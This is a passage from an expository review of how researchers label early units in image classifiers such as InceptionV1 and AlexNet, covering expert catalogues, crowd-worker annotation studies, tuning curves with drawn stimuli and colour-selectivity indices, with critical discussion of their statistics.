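The last of the five layers, mixed3b, is the largest and most varied. Some of its units still respond to simple arrangements of colour, while others respond to small heads, spirals, S-shapes or fur that parts like hair. The team borrowed the mathematical term "evolute" for units that respond to curves facing away from the middle.

Boundary units are among the better understood. They combine several signs that one object ends and another begins, including edges, changes of colour and changes in the level of detail. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* lists the twenty mixed3b units with the strongest overall weights from the high-low frequency family, and eight of them help detect boundaries of some kind.

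Olah's team found many other units in the layer frustrating because they have no simple description in terms of low-level features, such as edges and textures, yet are not specific to any object. Some seem to be an early step toward detecting an animal's body part but still respond to many other things.

This may be because the unit responds to one consistent property that nobody has named, as the high-low frequency units did before someone coined the term. Or the unit may be polysemantic, in which case there is no single property to name. A sorter with a few minutes and a page of mixed examples often can't tell which is true.

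For that reason, the uncategorised share of a layer is a poor estimate of the share that people cannot describe. A unit could have one clear feature but no similar units to form a family with. A unit can also belong to a family and still combine separate features. For example, the catalogue includes "double curve" units, which respond to curves at two very different angles. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, later split one of them mainly into two single-curve features and a remaining double-curve feature. Gorton also split a conv2d1 unit, which the team had been unable to categorise, into several simpler features.

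### How much weight the sorting can bear

Olah's team calls the families "ad-hoc". It suspects that some are real, but says that many others are categories of convenience or ones in which it has little confidence. It compares the work to Mendeleev's reputed habit of arranging the chemical elements on cards, where the arrangement proved useful before anyone had a theory to explain it. The team leaves open whether early features fall into fundamental groups or the catalogue is a convenient but somewhat arbitrary arrangement.

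The experts could check their descriptions against the weights, which people working from images alone cannot do. For complex Gabor, black-and-white and high-low frequency units, the weights could have contradicted what the images suggested but did not, so the descriptions of those families are fairly convincing. The weights are weaker evidence for a unit that got a few minutes of attention, because they can be interpreted only through the descriptions of other units, which the same people wrote.

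The catalogue includes no measure of agreement between sorters. One team sorted the units, and it reports no second sorting by people who had not seen the first. Such a test would be easy to set up, but it would need to account for agreement by chance. In conv2d0, two people who assigned units at random, in the proportions 44%, 41% and 15%, would agree on about 38% of them (0.44² + 0.41² + 0.15² ≈ 0.38). Whoever ran the test would also have to decide whether to give the second team the list of families. Sharing the list would make agreement more likely, but the test would then not show whether the second team would have drawn up a different one.

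Dey and colleagues used a different method to study the first two layers. They recorded each layer's activations at a random position in each of a million images and used independent component analysis, a statistical method, to find 16 directions along which the activations varied. Then they synthesised images for points along each direction and looked for the property that changed. They had first tested the method on an artificial bank of 28 Gabor filters whose properties they knew, and it had recovered stripe width, angle and phase.

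In InceptionV1, they found all seven expected properties in both layers: the same three, plus contrasts between four pairs of colours. However, the researchers took the expected properties from the catalogue and judged by eye whether an image sequence matched them, which they warn invites confirmation bias. They also had no expectations for the low-frequency, multicolour and hatch families, or for uncategorised units, so the result supports the best-known families but provides little evidence about the rest.

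### Are the families natural groups?

Of the later work covered here, only Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, tried to recover the families automatically in a whole layer. The method builds on the sparse autoencoder, a model trained to reconstruct a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Gorton took each image in 32 versions, 16 rotations with and without a mirror flip, and trained a model to reconstruct mixed3b's activations for all 32 from the layer's activations for the original image.

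Each learned feature f then has one block of numbers for every version of the image. To compare two features, Gorton rearranged the blocks of one in every way that corresponds to a rotation or flip, and kept the best match:

Sᵢⱼ = max over g of cos(fᵢ, g(fⱼ)),

where g is a rotation or flip and cos measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Two curve features at different angles can therefore count as almost identical. When Gorton plotted the features so that similar ones lay close together, they formed clusters that "largely correspond" to the families people had proposed for the layer. Features from an ordinary sparse autoencoder formed less distinct groups.

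This is encouraging, but it doesn't repeat the hand sorting, because Gorton clustered learned features, each of which may combine many units. Gorton also doesn't report how many features fell into the expected family. The comparison with the ordinary autoencoder used a similarity measure that doesn't allow for rotation, which probably explains part of the difference. One cluster contains both divots and corners and runs gradually from curved to angular, so a sorter could put the line between those two names almost anywhere.

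Rotation seems to explain why many families exist. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (2020), by members of the same team, shows that networks learn several transformed copies of one feature, connected by correspondingly symmetric weights, without being designed to. If a photograph contains curves at every angle, a network that uses curves needs a unit for each range of angles. Such a family reflects how the units behave as well as being convenient for sorting, since turning the image makes a different member respond.

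AlexNet provides evidence that does not depend on hand sorting. *Branch Specialization* recounts that splitting the network across two graphics processors left black-and-white Gabor filters on one branch of the first layer and low-frequency colour units on the other. Krizhevsky and colleagues had noticed this in 2012, eight years before the catalogue. The division follows the boundary between the two first-layer families quite closely, which suggests that the boundary reflects something in the training.

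InceptionV1 has a similar pattern in a later layer, mixed3b, where Dynamically Typed reports that all 30 curve-related units lie in one of the layer's four branches. The separation is less clean for features that combine several units. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton found that even the features most concentrated on that branch had only about 80% of their weight there, though curve features were disproportionately common among them.

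The evidence that other networks have the same families is strongest for a few distinctive ones. Olah's colleagues state in *Curve Detectors* that every vision model they have explored in detail has curve units. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* identifies high-low frequency units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. The team was looking for these matches, and they don't show that a full sorting of ResNetV2-50's early units would produce the same list of families.

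The evidence for newer designs is broader but much coarser. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) compares models that include vision transformers. Its test set has 900 images in nine groups, and the images in each group have similar values for one low-level property. In the early layers of every model, more than 48% of an image's nearest neighbours came from a matching group. Chance would give about 11% if every image belonged to only one group. The early layers of these models organise images by simple properties, but they could do so even without units that a person could sort into families.

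The most independent support for any of the less obvious families predates the catalogue. Entezari and Bair (2019) tested AlexNet with simple shapes that neuroscientists had previously shown to macaques, and found many units selective for blur. A prominent group responded to boundaries between sharp and blurred areas. Blurring removes fine detail, so these are probably much the same kind of unit as the high-low frequency family. If so, two teams using different methods described the same family, and their names for it, "blur contrast" and "high-low frequency", would lead to similar predictions for most photographs.

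## Asking crowd workers to name what a unit responds to

In crowd studies, researchers pay many people small sums to look at the same images. This can show how often two people would describe a unit in the same way, which a catalogue compiled by one team cannot. The workers don't see any weights, and in one large study they took about half a minute per unit.

The main figures for early layers come from *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) and the longer version by Zhou and colleagues. Both papers present a program that labels units automatically, and they use human labels mainly to judge that program. The units came from an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene, such as kitchens and coasts, rather than the objects in ImageNet.

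### From sixty images to one phrase

The human labels came from an earlier project, *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014), which recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each unit, a worker saw the 60 images that activated it most strongly, each cut down to the region that activated the unit. The worker described the common theme in their own words, such as "blue" or "vertical lines", and marked the images that did not fit it. To catch careless answers, the researchers added three images that clearly did not belong, and workers could submit the task only if they had marked all three.

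According to the longer version of *Network Dissection*, three people described each unit independently and said how confident they were. The researchers then represented the unit with the most common phrase if the raters agreed, and with the most confident rater's phrase if they didn't. The published figures cover only the steps after this choice, so they don't include how often the three raters agreed unprompted.

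The chosen phrase had to pass two more stages. First, raters saw the phrase with the unit's images and said whether it was valid. Units whose phrases passed counted as interpretable, and only those went on to a blind vote. In that vote, raters saw fifteen images with highlighted patches and voted on whether the phrase described most of them. The researchers mixed the human phrases with the program's labels and did not tell raters which was which.

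The blind vote was probably a little easier to pass than it sounds, because people wrote the phrases after looking at 60 images, but the voters saw only 15 of the images that activated the unit most strongly, which tend to resemble one another more.

### Results by layer

The table gives the human results for all five convolutional layers. The last column is the product of the two before it, an estimate of the share of all units in a layer that had a phrase that passed both stages.

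| Layer | Passed the validity check | Approved in the blind vote | Passed both, out of all units |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 82% | 49% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 76% | 37% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 83% | 53% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 82% | 55% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 91% | 69% |

Bau and colleagues concluded that people are better at "recognizing and agreeing upon high-level visual concepts" than at doing the same for the shapes and textures of lower layers. The figures support this only in part, because approval in the blind vote is almost the same in conv1, conv3 and conv4, lower in conv2, and clearly higher only in conv5.

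The blind vote also leaves out units whose phrases had already failed: 39 of 96 in conv1 and 130 of 256 in conv2, but only 62 of 256 in conv5. Including them would almost certainly have widened the gap between the lowest layers and the highest, as the last column suggests. So the selection makes the 82% for conv1 look too good, but it doesn't undermine Bau and colleagues' conclusion.

The small number of units is a more serious problem. The percentages that Zhou and colleagues give for each type of unit all correspond to whole numbers of units, which suggests that each unit received a single verdict. If so, voters rejected about 10 of 57 phrases in conv1 and 18 of 194 in conv5. A gap of that size would arise by chance roughly one time in ten, so the comparison of 82% with 91% adds little to the case against the lower layers. That case rests mostly on conv2, where voters rejected about 30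 of 126 phrases, and on the validity check, where conv1 scored 59% and conv5 scored 76%. Both results are much harder to explain by chance.

In the original 2014 data, each worker marked which of the 60 images fitted the theme they had named. In every layer, about 60% of units had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of the images, so by this measure early layers are no harder to describe than late ones.

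Perhaps workers can find a common theme about equally often at any depth, but other people are less willing to accept their wording in the lower layers, which would fit both results. However, "about 60%" is a rough figure, and vague themes would have raised it.

### Are textures the hard part?

Zhou and colleagues claim that textures are especially hard to label, based on a breakdown of the blind vote by type of unit. The table below shows the share of phrases that voters approved and the number of units for the three largest types.

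| Layer | Colour units | Texture units | Object units |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 92% of 36 | 68% of 19 | 50% of 2 |
| conv2 | 80% of 45 | 81% of 53 | 68% of 22 |
| conv3 | 82% of 44 | 83% of 64 | 84% of 109 |
| conv4 | 84% of 19 | 81% of 72 | 83% of 127 |
| conv5 | 100% of 12 | 96% of 23 | 90% of 114 |

In conv1, texture phrases did much worse than colour phrases. But the 68% figure comes from only 19 units (13 of 19), so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 85%. If texture phrases were no harder than colour phrases, a gap this large would still occur about one time in twenty.

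The pattern also doesn't hold in the other layers. Texture phrases did slightly better than colour phrases in conv2 and conv3, and better than object phrases in conv5. Across all five layers, voters approved about 82% of texture phrases, 84% of object phrases and 85% of colour phrases. The claim that textures are especially hard therefore depends almost entirely on the 19 units in the first layer.

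It also matters who decided that those 19 were texture units, but Zhou and colleagues don't explain this. Their six types (colour, texture, material, part, object and scene) are exactly the categories of Broden, the collection of labelled images from which their program takes its labels. The workers in 2014 had sorted their own phrases into six different groups. One of these, "simple elements and colors", included both "horizontal lines" and "blue", so the workers' groups alone could not have separated lines from colours.

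So the researchers probably either sorted the human phrases again by hand or gave each unit the type of the label that the program chose for it. In the second case, the 68% would apply to units that the program had matched to a texture, whatever phrase the worker wrote, and voters approved only 37% of the program's labels in conv1.

"Texture" probably means something different in the first layer than in the fifth. Broden has no category for edges or lines, but its textures include "striped" and "banded", so those are the closest labels for a first-layer Gabor filter. The 19 texture units in conv1 are probably mostly edge and stripe filters. If so, the gap in that layer is between naming a colour and naming an oriented pattern.

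The breakdown also helps explain the dip in conv2. Among colour and texture units alone, approval is between 81% and 84% in each of the first four layers. Conv2's overall rate is lower because it has 28 units of other types, nearly all of them objects or scenes, and voters approved only about 17 of the phrases for these. It would be odd for a second-layer unit to detect an object, since its receptive field is only 51 pixels wide. For these units, workers may have named the object in the photograph instead of the pattern in the patch.

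Conv5 remains ahead even on colours and textures, with about 34 of 35 phrases approved, so its lead is not simply due to having more objects, which are supposed to be easier to name. Deeper units may respond more selectively, which would make their top images more alike whatever the theme.

### Three captions for every unit

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) later collected many more descriptions and kept all of them. They used these to train MILAN, a program that writes captions for units, which they present in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*. Three workers described each of about 20,000 units from seven networks, including two versions of AlexNet and two of ResNet-152. The resulting 60,000 or so captions include some for the first convolutional layer of each of those four classifiers.

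Each worker saw the fifteen images that activated a unit most, with the active regions highlighted, and wrote a one-sentence caption summarising what the regions showed. The instructions warned that the regions might show one thing or several. Workers first had to pass a short test in which they picked the best description for each of two units from another network. They earned eight cents per caption.

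Three captions for a second-layer AlexNet unit, for example, were "red objects", "bright red and yellow objects" and "bright glowing areas that include yellow". The captions overlap, but they differ on whether the unit responds to red, yellow or brightness, so they would lead to different predictions about its response to a dull red brick or a lemon.

Hernandez and colleagues measured agreement with BERTScore, which uses a language model to match the words of one text with the most similar words in another. The average was 0.25 for the AlexNet trained on ImageNet and 0.27 for the one trained on scenes. The corresponding averages for ResNet-152 were 0.21 and 0.17. Each average combines all of a network's layers, so it cannot show whether early units are harder to describe.

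*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) reports how similar the three captions of each unit were at different depths, for 103 units in a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet. It uses three measures of similarity, all of which convert text into lists of numbers. Average CLIP similarity was 0.764 in the first of the network's four blocks of layers, 0.798 in the second, 0.803 in the third and 0.785 in the fourth. The other two measures were also slightly lower in the first block than in the next two.

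This seems to mildly support the view that early units are harder to describe, but there are two good reasons not to rely on it. Bai and colleagues included a unit only if at least two of its captions were very similar, so they removed most of the disagreement in advance. The first block of ResNet-152 also contains several convolutional layers and comes after another one, so its units are not as early as those in AlexNet's conv1.

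The worst problem is that the similarity measures can score an empty label about as high as human captions, or higher. To test the measures, Bai and colleagues gave every unit the label "depictions", which is true of any photograph. Its average CLIP similarity to the human captions was 0.786, compared with 0.788 between the human captions themselves. On another measure, MPNet, "depictions" scored twice as high as the captions did with each other (0.25 against 0.12). Such measures can't be trusted to detect a difference of three or four hundredths between layers. Bai and colleagues concluded that the captions are too noisy to judge the quality of labels.

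In the AlexNet trained on scenes, workers used 297 different words to describe the 256 units in conv2 and 486 to describe the 256 units in conv5, even though the captions for conv2 were slightly longer. They also used more adjectives for layers closer to the input image. In the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, adjectives made up 24% of the words for conv1 and 10% for conv5.

The captions for ResNet-152 differ from those for AlexNet even in the first layer. The ImageNet versions of both networks have 64 first-layer units, and captions for both average about five words. But workers used 285 different words for ResNet-152 and 185 for AlexNet, and the share of adjectives was about half as large for ResNet-152. The ResNet units may respond to a wider range of things, or people may have agreed less about them. The noisy first-layer filters that Kihara and colleagues found in a smaller ResNet would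 fit the second explanation. Either way, first layers in newer networks may be harder to describe than the AlexNet results suggest.

### Why annotators disagree

Some disagreement comes from workers' mistakes rather than from the units. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured how often crowd workers make such mistakes in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. They chose five units with unambiguous labels, such as "lizard", from a late layer of ResNet-50, and asked nine workers whether each image contained what the label named. They checked the answers against the ImageNet categories and found that 13% were wrong.

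If raters made mistakes at the same rate in the *Network Dissection* vote, a perfect phrase would get only about 87% of individual votes. The comparison is rough because those raters judged fifteen images at once. Still, it suggests 82% approval in conv1 may be close to the best such a vote could produce.

Workers' mistakes matter more when a feature is rare. If 10 images in 1,000 contain a lizard, workers with a 13% error rate would correctly mark about 9 of them, but would also wrongly mark about 129 of the other 990. Edges and colours are much more common than lizards, so this problem should be less severe for early units.

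The captions for conv2 units may use a small vocabulary because everyday language lacks words for orientation, spacing and phase. This could also explain the gap between colours and textures in conv1, if the texture units there actually respond to edges and stripes.

A lack of vocabulary should make workers' labels vague more than it makes them inconsistent, and an agreement score can't detect vagueness. If workers have only the word "lines" for a dozen units that respond to stripes at different angles, they will agree perfectly on all twelve but fail to tell them apart.

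One could test this explanation by letting some workers rotate, widen and shift a picture of a stripe until it matched the patches, and comparing their answers with those of workers who could only write. None of these crowd studies made this comparison. Oikarinen and colleagues also warn that non-expert workers may prefer simple descriptions to ones that require specialist knowledge. A crowd vote might therefore reject an exact phrase that an expert would accept.

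Early units respond to such small parts of an image that workers may struggle to see what is there. In 2014, Zhou and colleagues measured the size of these regions by covering part of each image with an 11 by 11 pixel square of random noise, moving it to about 5,000 positions, and recording where it changed a unit's activation. In the network trained on scenes, the region that affected a unit was on average 18 pixels wide after the first layer and its pooling step, 37 after the second, 52 in the third layer, 60 in the fourth and 72 after the fifth.

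An 18-pixel square covers less than 1% of an AlexNet input image, but size alone can't explain the voting results. The region doubles in width from conv1 to conv2, while approval falls from 82% to 76%. In conv3 and conv4, the region is about three times as wide as in conv1, with almost the same approval. The features also change from layer to layer, and larger patches may contain more to disagree about. Researchers would have to show the same patches at different magnifications to separate the effect of size from that of content.

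**Naming the object.** Workers who see a highlighted patch in a photograph of a cat may name the cat instead of describing the patch. The poor results for object and scene phrases in conv2 suggest that this happened, but the evidence is weaker because it is unclear who assigned the types. In a clearer example from the MILAN captions, one worker described a unit in the third layer of AlexNet as "whiskers of animals and flowers", while two others wrote "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus".

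The caption about whiskers lists the things in the photographs, while the other two describe a pattern of lines that whiskers and flowers share. Only those two would help anyone predict the unit's response to a bicycle wheel. Giving some workers only the patches and others the whole photographs would show how much the surroundings affect their answers, but these studies did not make that comparison with human annotators.

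The three captions may also all be correct descriptions of the same fifteen images, in which case the workers agree about what they see and differ only in how they word it. The *Network Dissection* vote can't show whether this is so, because the paper had reduced each unit to one phrase before the vote. The similarity scores can't show it either, since "depictions" scores so highly.

A simple test is to have each worker vote on the captions the others wrote. If all three accepted all three captions, their disagreement would be mostly about wording. If the worker who saw radiating lines rejected "thin lines in a row", the disagreement would be about the feature itself.

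Both the *Network Dissection* vote and the MILAN captions used only the fifteen images that activated a unit most, so neither covers weaker responses. Oikarinen and colleagues sampled images from the whole range of activations in a crowd study comparing several programs that write labels. The program that did best fits its labels to the whole range, and they think this is probably why it did best. They tested only late layers, but weaker responses should matter at least as much in early ones, where many units respond moderately to a wide variety of patterns.

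Unlike the other causes, this one does not make annotators disagree, because they all see the same images. It may even make agreement easier. For example, every annotator could write "lines" for one of InceptionV1's line units without learning that small curves also activate it.

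## Testing a label with artificial images

Crowd workers saw only photographs that strongly activated a unit, and photographs differ in many ways at once. To test whether a unit responds to edges tilted thirty degrees, a researcher can instead draw such an edge, rotate it a few degrees at a time, and plot the activation at each angle. This plot is called a tuning curve.

The method comes from neurophysiology. *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Fu, 2023), a University of Washington master's thesis, describes how David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel projected light and dark bars onto a screen in front of anaesthetised cats in the 1950s. They recorded from single cells in the primary visual cortex and found some that responded best to bars at one orientation. They later found cells whose response weakened when a bar grew past a certain length. They could not have discovered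 this with bars of a single length.

Later experimenters drew more elaborate shapes. Oleskiw et al. (2014) describe a set of 51 outlines, each made of four to eight segments with one of five curvatures. Neurophysiologists rotated these outlines in steps of 45 degrees. Fu puts the full set at 366 images.

The greyscale filter from the first section, with columns −1, 0, 1, shows what a tuning curve adds to a label. Suppose that a patch is mid-grey in the centre and brightens by one third per pixel in the direction θ, where θ = 0° means from left to right. The pixel at (i, j), counted from the centre, has the value 0.5 + (i cos θ + j sin θ)/3. Multiplying by the weights and adding up gives 2 cos θ, so the activation, ignoring the filter's constant, is

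max(0, 2 cos θ).

The activation is 2 at 0°, 1.41 at 45°, 1 at 60°, and zero from 90° to 270°. Unlike the label "vertical edge", the curve shows which side is dark and how far the edge can tilt before the activation halves. But its height depends on how steep a gradient the investigator chose. A gradient half as steep would halve every value.

### Ten curve units

In the most thorough study of this kind, published in 2020, Nick Cammarata and others on Olah's team investigated ten units from a family of curve detectors in mixed3b. *Zoom In* describes these units as responding to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. The team had expected the investigation to take a week, but it took months.

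"Curve Detectors" first took photographs that activated one of the units, rotated them, and recorded the activation of every unit in the family. Each unit's activation rose and fell in a bell shape around one angle, and as it fell, the next unit's activation rose. But the rotated photographs still showed the original objects, such as clocks, so this test could not show that the curve alone caused the activations.

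The team therefore drew curves of varying orientation and radius and plotted the activation for every combination as a heat map. The best drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the unit's average on photographs, and had about the same orientation and curvature as the unit's feature visualisation.

On the heat map, the region of strong activation is roughly a triangle, covering a wide range of orientations for tight curves and a narrow range for gentle ones. This happens because an arc of length L and radius r turns through L/r radians. An arc 60 pixels long turns through about 115° if its radius is 30 pixels, 57° if it is 60, and 14° if it is 240. For the same length, a tighter arc contains more directions, so some part of it will match the unit at more rotations. A label such as "curve facing up, within 30 degrees" could therefore be right at one radius and wrong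 at another.

The triangle also has thin streaks, where changes in orientation or radius that a person can barely see sometimes shift the activation by several standard deviations. The team considers the units fragile in this respect and found the same problem in Gabor units as early as conv2d1. A smooth tuning curve is therefore a kind of average, and even a precise label will sometimes be wrong about an individual image.

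To compare layers, the team plotted the tuning curves around a circle, with the angle showing the orientation of the curve in the image and the distance from the centre showing the activation. Curve units in conv2d2 and mixed3a had a main peak and a weaker one about 180° away, which the team calls an "echo". Units in mixed3b had no echoes. Someone who saw only the images that most strongly activate a mixed3a unit and a mixed3b unit might label both "upward curve", although the mixed3a unit also responds weakly to downward curves.

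*Zoom In* claims that the curve family covers every orientation, but the circular plot for mixed3b had two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. The "double curve" units partly fill these gaps, and Gorton later found more curve features, represented by combinations of units, that fill gaps in the family.

### Eight hundred patches labelled by hand

Drawings show how a unit responds to clean curves on plain backgrounds, which are rare in photographs. To find out what the activations mean in practice, Cammarata labelled more than 800 photographic patches for one of the ten units, number 379, without seeing how strongly each patch activated it. The sample contained a fixed number of patches from each band of activation and included patches with negative sums, which the rectifier would set to zero.

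He sorted the patches into four groups: curves close to the unit's orientation, imperfect curves, images without a curve, and curves more than 45 degrees off. The groups fell into clearly different ranges of activation. Strong activations came from the first group, and weaker ones came from curves that were too flat, tilted or broken by an angle. Sums near zero came mostly from straight lines or images without arcs, and the most negative sums came from curves facing the wrong way.

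This is good evidence that a strong activation indicates a curve. It is much less certain that a curve will produce a strong activation. Unit 379 is active in only about 11% of cases, and usually weakly. Because weak and zero activations are so much more common than strong ones, most patches in the dataset that would count as curves seem to produce weak or zero activations.

Labelling error is part of the explanation. Suppose that one patch in 1,000 contains a curve and strongly activates the unit, and that the labeller mistakenly sees a matching curve in 1% of the other 999. The labeller would then record about eleven curves, ten of them in patches that activate the unit little or not at all. The team gives this as its reason for not reporting what share of all curves the unit detects.

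It used a different measure, x · p(x), which weights each activation x by its size as well as its frequency. This makes a large difference because the unit's positive activations follow an exponential distribution. Activations above three times the mean make up e⁻³, or about 5%, of the positive cases, but contribute 4e⁻³, or about 20%, of the total activation.

On this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. The other 45% came from patches Cammarata had put in the remaining two groups, a large share for a unit said to detect only curves.

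The team attributes the remainder to labelling errors and noisy images. Cammarata had trouble with faint curves because he began to see afterimages after looking at so many similar patches. To check, the team multiplied the activation of each mixed3a unit by its weight to unit 379 and synthesised an image from the result. This revealed a subtle curve in many of the patches labelled as having none.

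Testing the curve label with a synthesised image is helpful but slightly circular. According to *Zoom In*, the mixed3b curve units are built mainly from smaller curve and line units, so an image synthesised from those smaller units' contributions will tend to contain pieces of curve. Having a second person label the same patches would be a more independent check, especially if they did not already think the unit detected curves.

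### Could the units detect something else?

A drawn arc on a plain background is enough to activate unit 379, which rules out the label "clock". That label would be reasonable for someone who saw only the photographs that activate the unit most strongly, since many of them show clocks. The team also filled in the drawn shapes and changed their colours, which made little difference to the unit's response.

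A more serious alternative is that the units respond to any edge in the right orientation, curved or straight. To test this, the team drew corners made of two straight lines. A unit responded when either line matched the direction of its preferred curve, and most strongly when the corner as a whole was closest to that curve. Peak activation rose with each step as the team gradually rounded the corner.

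Straight edges activate these units, but less than curves do. The team treats a straight edge as a curve of infinite radius, so it counts the weaker response as part of the same feature. A sceptic could instead call them edge detectors that respond best to curved edges. Both descriptions predict the same activations for these drawings, so the disagreement is mostly about what to call the units.

The feature visualisations showed something that neither word covers. Short lines at right angles to the curve raise the activation a little, an effect the team calls "combing". It may come from wheels with spokes and clocks with marks around the rim, or from how the network builds the units, as a side effect. The team does not favour any explanation.

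Researchers can also test an account of a unit by building a copy from it. *Curve Circuits* describes artificial curve units with hand-set weights, whose activations approximate those of the real units across a range of radii and orientations. But the copies were not robust to changes in colour and texture, so the account explains the real units' response to curve shape better than it explains their robustness to those changes.

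*Zoom In* lists seven lines of evidence for the curve label, including the drawings, the rotated photographs and the hand-built copies. This evidence makes a common and strong second cause of activation unlikely, though the paper says it doesn't fully exclude a rare one.

### A feature that needed a new name

The label "curve" and the properties to vary when testing it were obvious. The high-low frequency units in mixed3a were harder to label, and *Zoom In* reports that the researchers were initially confused by them. The photographs that activate one of these units include the latticework of a microphone, the head feathers of a hummingbird, the text of a watermark, and the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen. No everyday word describes what they have in common, which is a place where fine detail meets a smooth area.

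Once the team had named the feature, it could draw artificial images of it. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. The researchers rotated these images and varied the ratio between the two frequencies. Each of the fifteen units responded to a limited range of orientations, and together they covered all 360 degrees.

They then tested the two groups of conv2d2 units that feed the family, using images that each had a single frequency. As expected, one group responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, almost regardless of orientation. This matters because the evidence from the weights depended on the descriptions of those groups being correct.

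The high-frequency group also seems to respond slightly to bright greens and magentas, which might explain why the family's feature visualisations show those two colours on the detailed side. Artificial images that vary only in orientation and frequency ratio would not reveal this response to colour.

These tests show that people can describe a feature even if it has no everyday name. But an investigator has to suspect that a contrast in detail matters before drawing images that vary it, and here the suspicion came from looking at feature visualisations and photographs.

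### A colour score for every unit

Cammarata and the others spent months studying ten units, so nobody is likely to repeat that for a whole network. A selectivity index summarizes a unit's response to one property as a single number. It is quicker because a program can calculate it for every unit.

Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, defined such an index for colour. It is not a tuning curve, since it uses photographs rather than drawings. For each unit, they took up to 100 of the patches that activated it most and averaged them, giving more weight to patches with higher activations. They then found the direction v along which the colours in this average image varied most, and compared it with the axis b that runs from black to white:

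α = (1/90) × arccos( b · v / (‖b‖ ‖v‖) ),

with the angle in degrees. An average image that varies only from dark to light scores 0, and one that varies only in hue scores 1.

They applied this to VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers trained on ImageNet. About 40% of the 96 units in the first layer were colour-selective, as were 30% of the 256 in the second and around 20% in deeper layers. The first-layer share is close to that in InceptionV1, where Olah's team classed about 41% of first-layer units as colour-contrast units. The agreement may be partly luck, because the networks are different and the share depends on the threshold for calling a unit selective.

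Averaging the patches can also make the index misleading. If a unit responds equally to red patches and green ones, the average may be greyish, and the unit will score low even though colour affects it strongly. Rafegas and colleagues give more weight to pixels on which the patches agree, but they accept that units with patches of varied colours will get low scores.

They also measured how far each unit's top images belonged to a single ImageNet category. Shallow layers showed essentially no such selectivity overall, yet the paper singles out a "digital-clock" unit in the second layer, where units have a receptive field only 27 pixels wide. This unit seems more likely to respond to a pattern of short bright strokes, which are common on digital clocks, than to detect clocks. Showing it a few drawings of such strokes would help test this.

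Fu's measure of colour sensitivity comes closer to an experiment, because it changes the images. Fu put the red, green and blue channels of 1,000 photographs in all six orders, then scored each unit by comparing how much its response varied across the orders with how much it varied across the photographs. Units with low scores mostly responded to particular greyscale patterns, while those with high scores responded to certain colours regardless of shape.

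### Where bars stop working

Fu's main experiment tested whether bars, the classic stimulus of neurophysiology, can be used to find the part of the image that a unit responds to. The full set had 33,984 images, with black and white bars in four lengths, three proportions, eight orientations and many positions. Fu showed them to AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet18, then made a map for each unit by combining the bars that produced its strongest responses.

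For comparison, Fu made a second map from the 100 photographic patches that activated the unit most, using the network's gradients to locate the pixels responsible. Covering parts of each patch in turn, as a check, gave almost the same maps.

In AlexNet's second layer, the horizontal centres of the two maps had a correlation of 0.81, so bars located most units fairly well. The correlation dropped quickly in later layers. VGG16 showed a similar decline, while the results for ResNet18 rose and fell from layer to layer, possibly because some of its connections skip layers. Fu concluded that mapping with bars is unreliable beyond the early-to-middle layers.

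Using coloured bars improved the maps for some units. One unit in AlexNet's third layer responds to magenta spots. The map made with black and white bars put its receptive field on the wrong side, but the one made with coloured bars was about right. The overall decline remained even with coloured bars.

We can infer little from these figures about the very first layers, where bars ought to work best. Fu left those layers out because many of the bars were unrecognisable in such small receptive fields. The experiment also tested where a unit responds, which is easier to establish than what it responds to.

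From the second layer on, no AlexNet unit responded as strongly to any bar as to its best photographic patch. For most of these units, the best black or white bar produced less than half the average response to the top ten patches. The label "bar at 45 degrees" might correctly identify the best bar for such a unit and still leave out most of what makes it respond.

The drawn curves did much better, but they were compared with the unit's average activation on photographs, whereas Fu compared bars with the photographs that activated a unit most. The two results are therefore compatible. Fu suggests that many units respond best to a combination of texture, colour and shape. If so, any plain shape will activate them less than the best photographs do.

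### An objection from neuroscience

Neuroscientists had already debated whether simple stimuli make the primary visual cortex (V1) seem better understood than it is. In *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, a set of slides for a 2004 book chapter written with David Field, Olshausen argues that researchers understood V1 much less well than the textbook account suggested.

Part of the argument is that researchers study a biased sample of cells. An electrode tends to pick up cells that produce large electrical signals, respond to the stimulus on the screen and fire often. Olshausen estimates that experiments miss 5–10% of cells because their signals are small, another 5–10% because they seem unresponsive, and 50–60% because they rarely fire. Even allowing for overlap, he estimates that researchers have adequately sampled only 40% of cells, and he calls that figure generous.

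A patch of 8 by 8 pixels with 64 levels of grey has 64⁶⁴ possible versions, more than 10¹⁰⁰. No experiment can test them all, so experimenters choose bars, spots and gratings. Olshausen asks whether the division of cells in the visual cortex into simple and complex is real or a result of testing them with bars. He adds that the pressure to tell a story leads investigators to show where a theory fits the data well rather than where it fits badly.

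Some of this does not apply to image classifiers. A program can record every unit in a layer, however rarely it is active, as Fu and Rafegas and colleagues did. Context also matters less. Olshausen cites a finding that ongoing activity in the surrounding population can account for 80% of the variation in a V1 cell's response. In a trained convolutional classifier, the same patch normally produces the same activation, and nothing outside the receptive field affects it.

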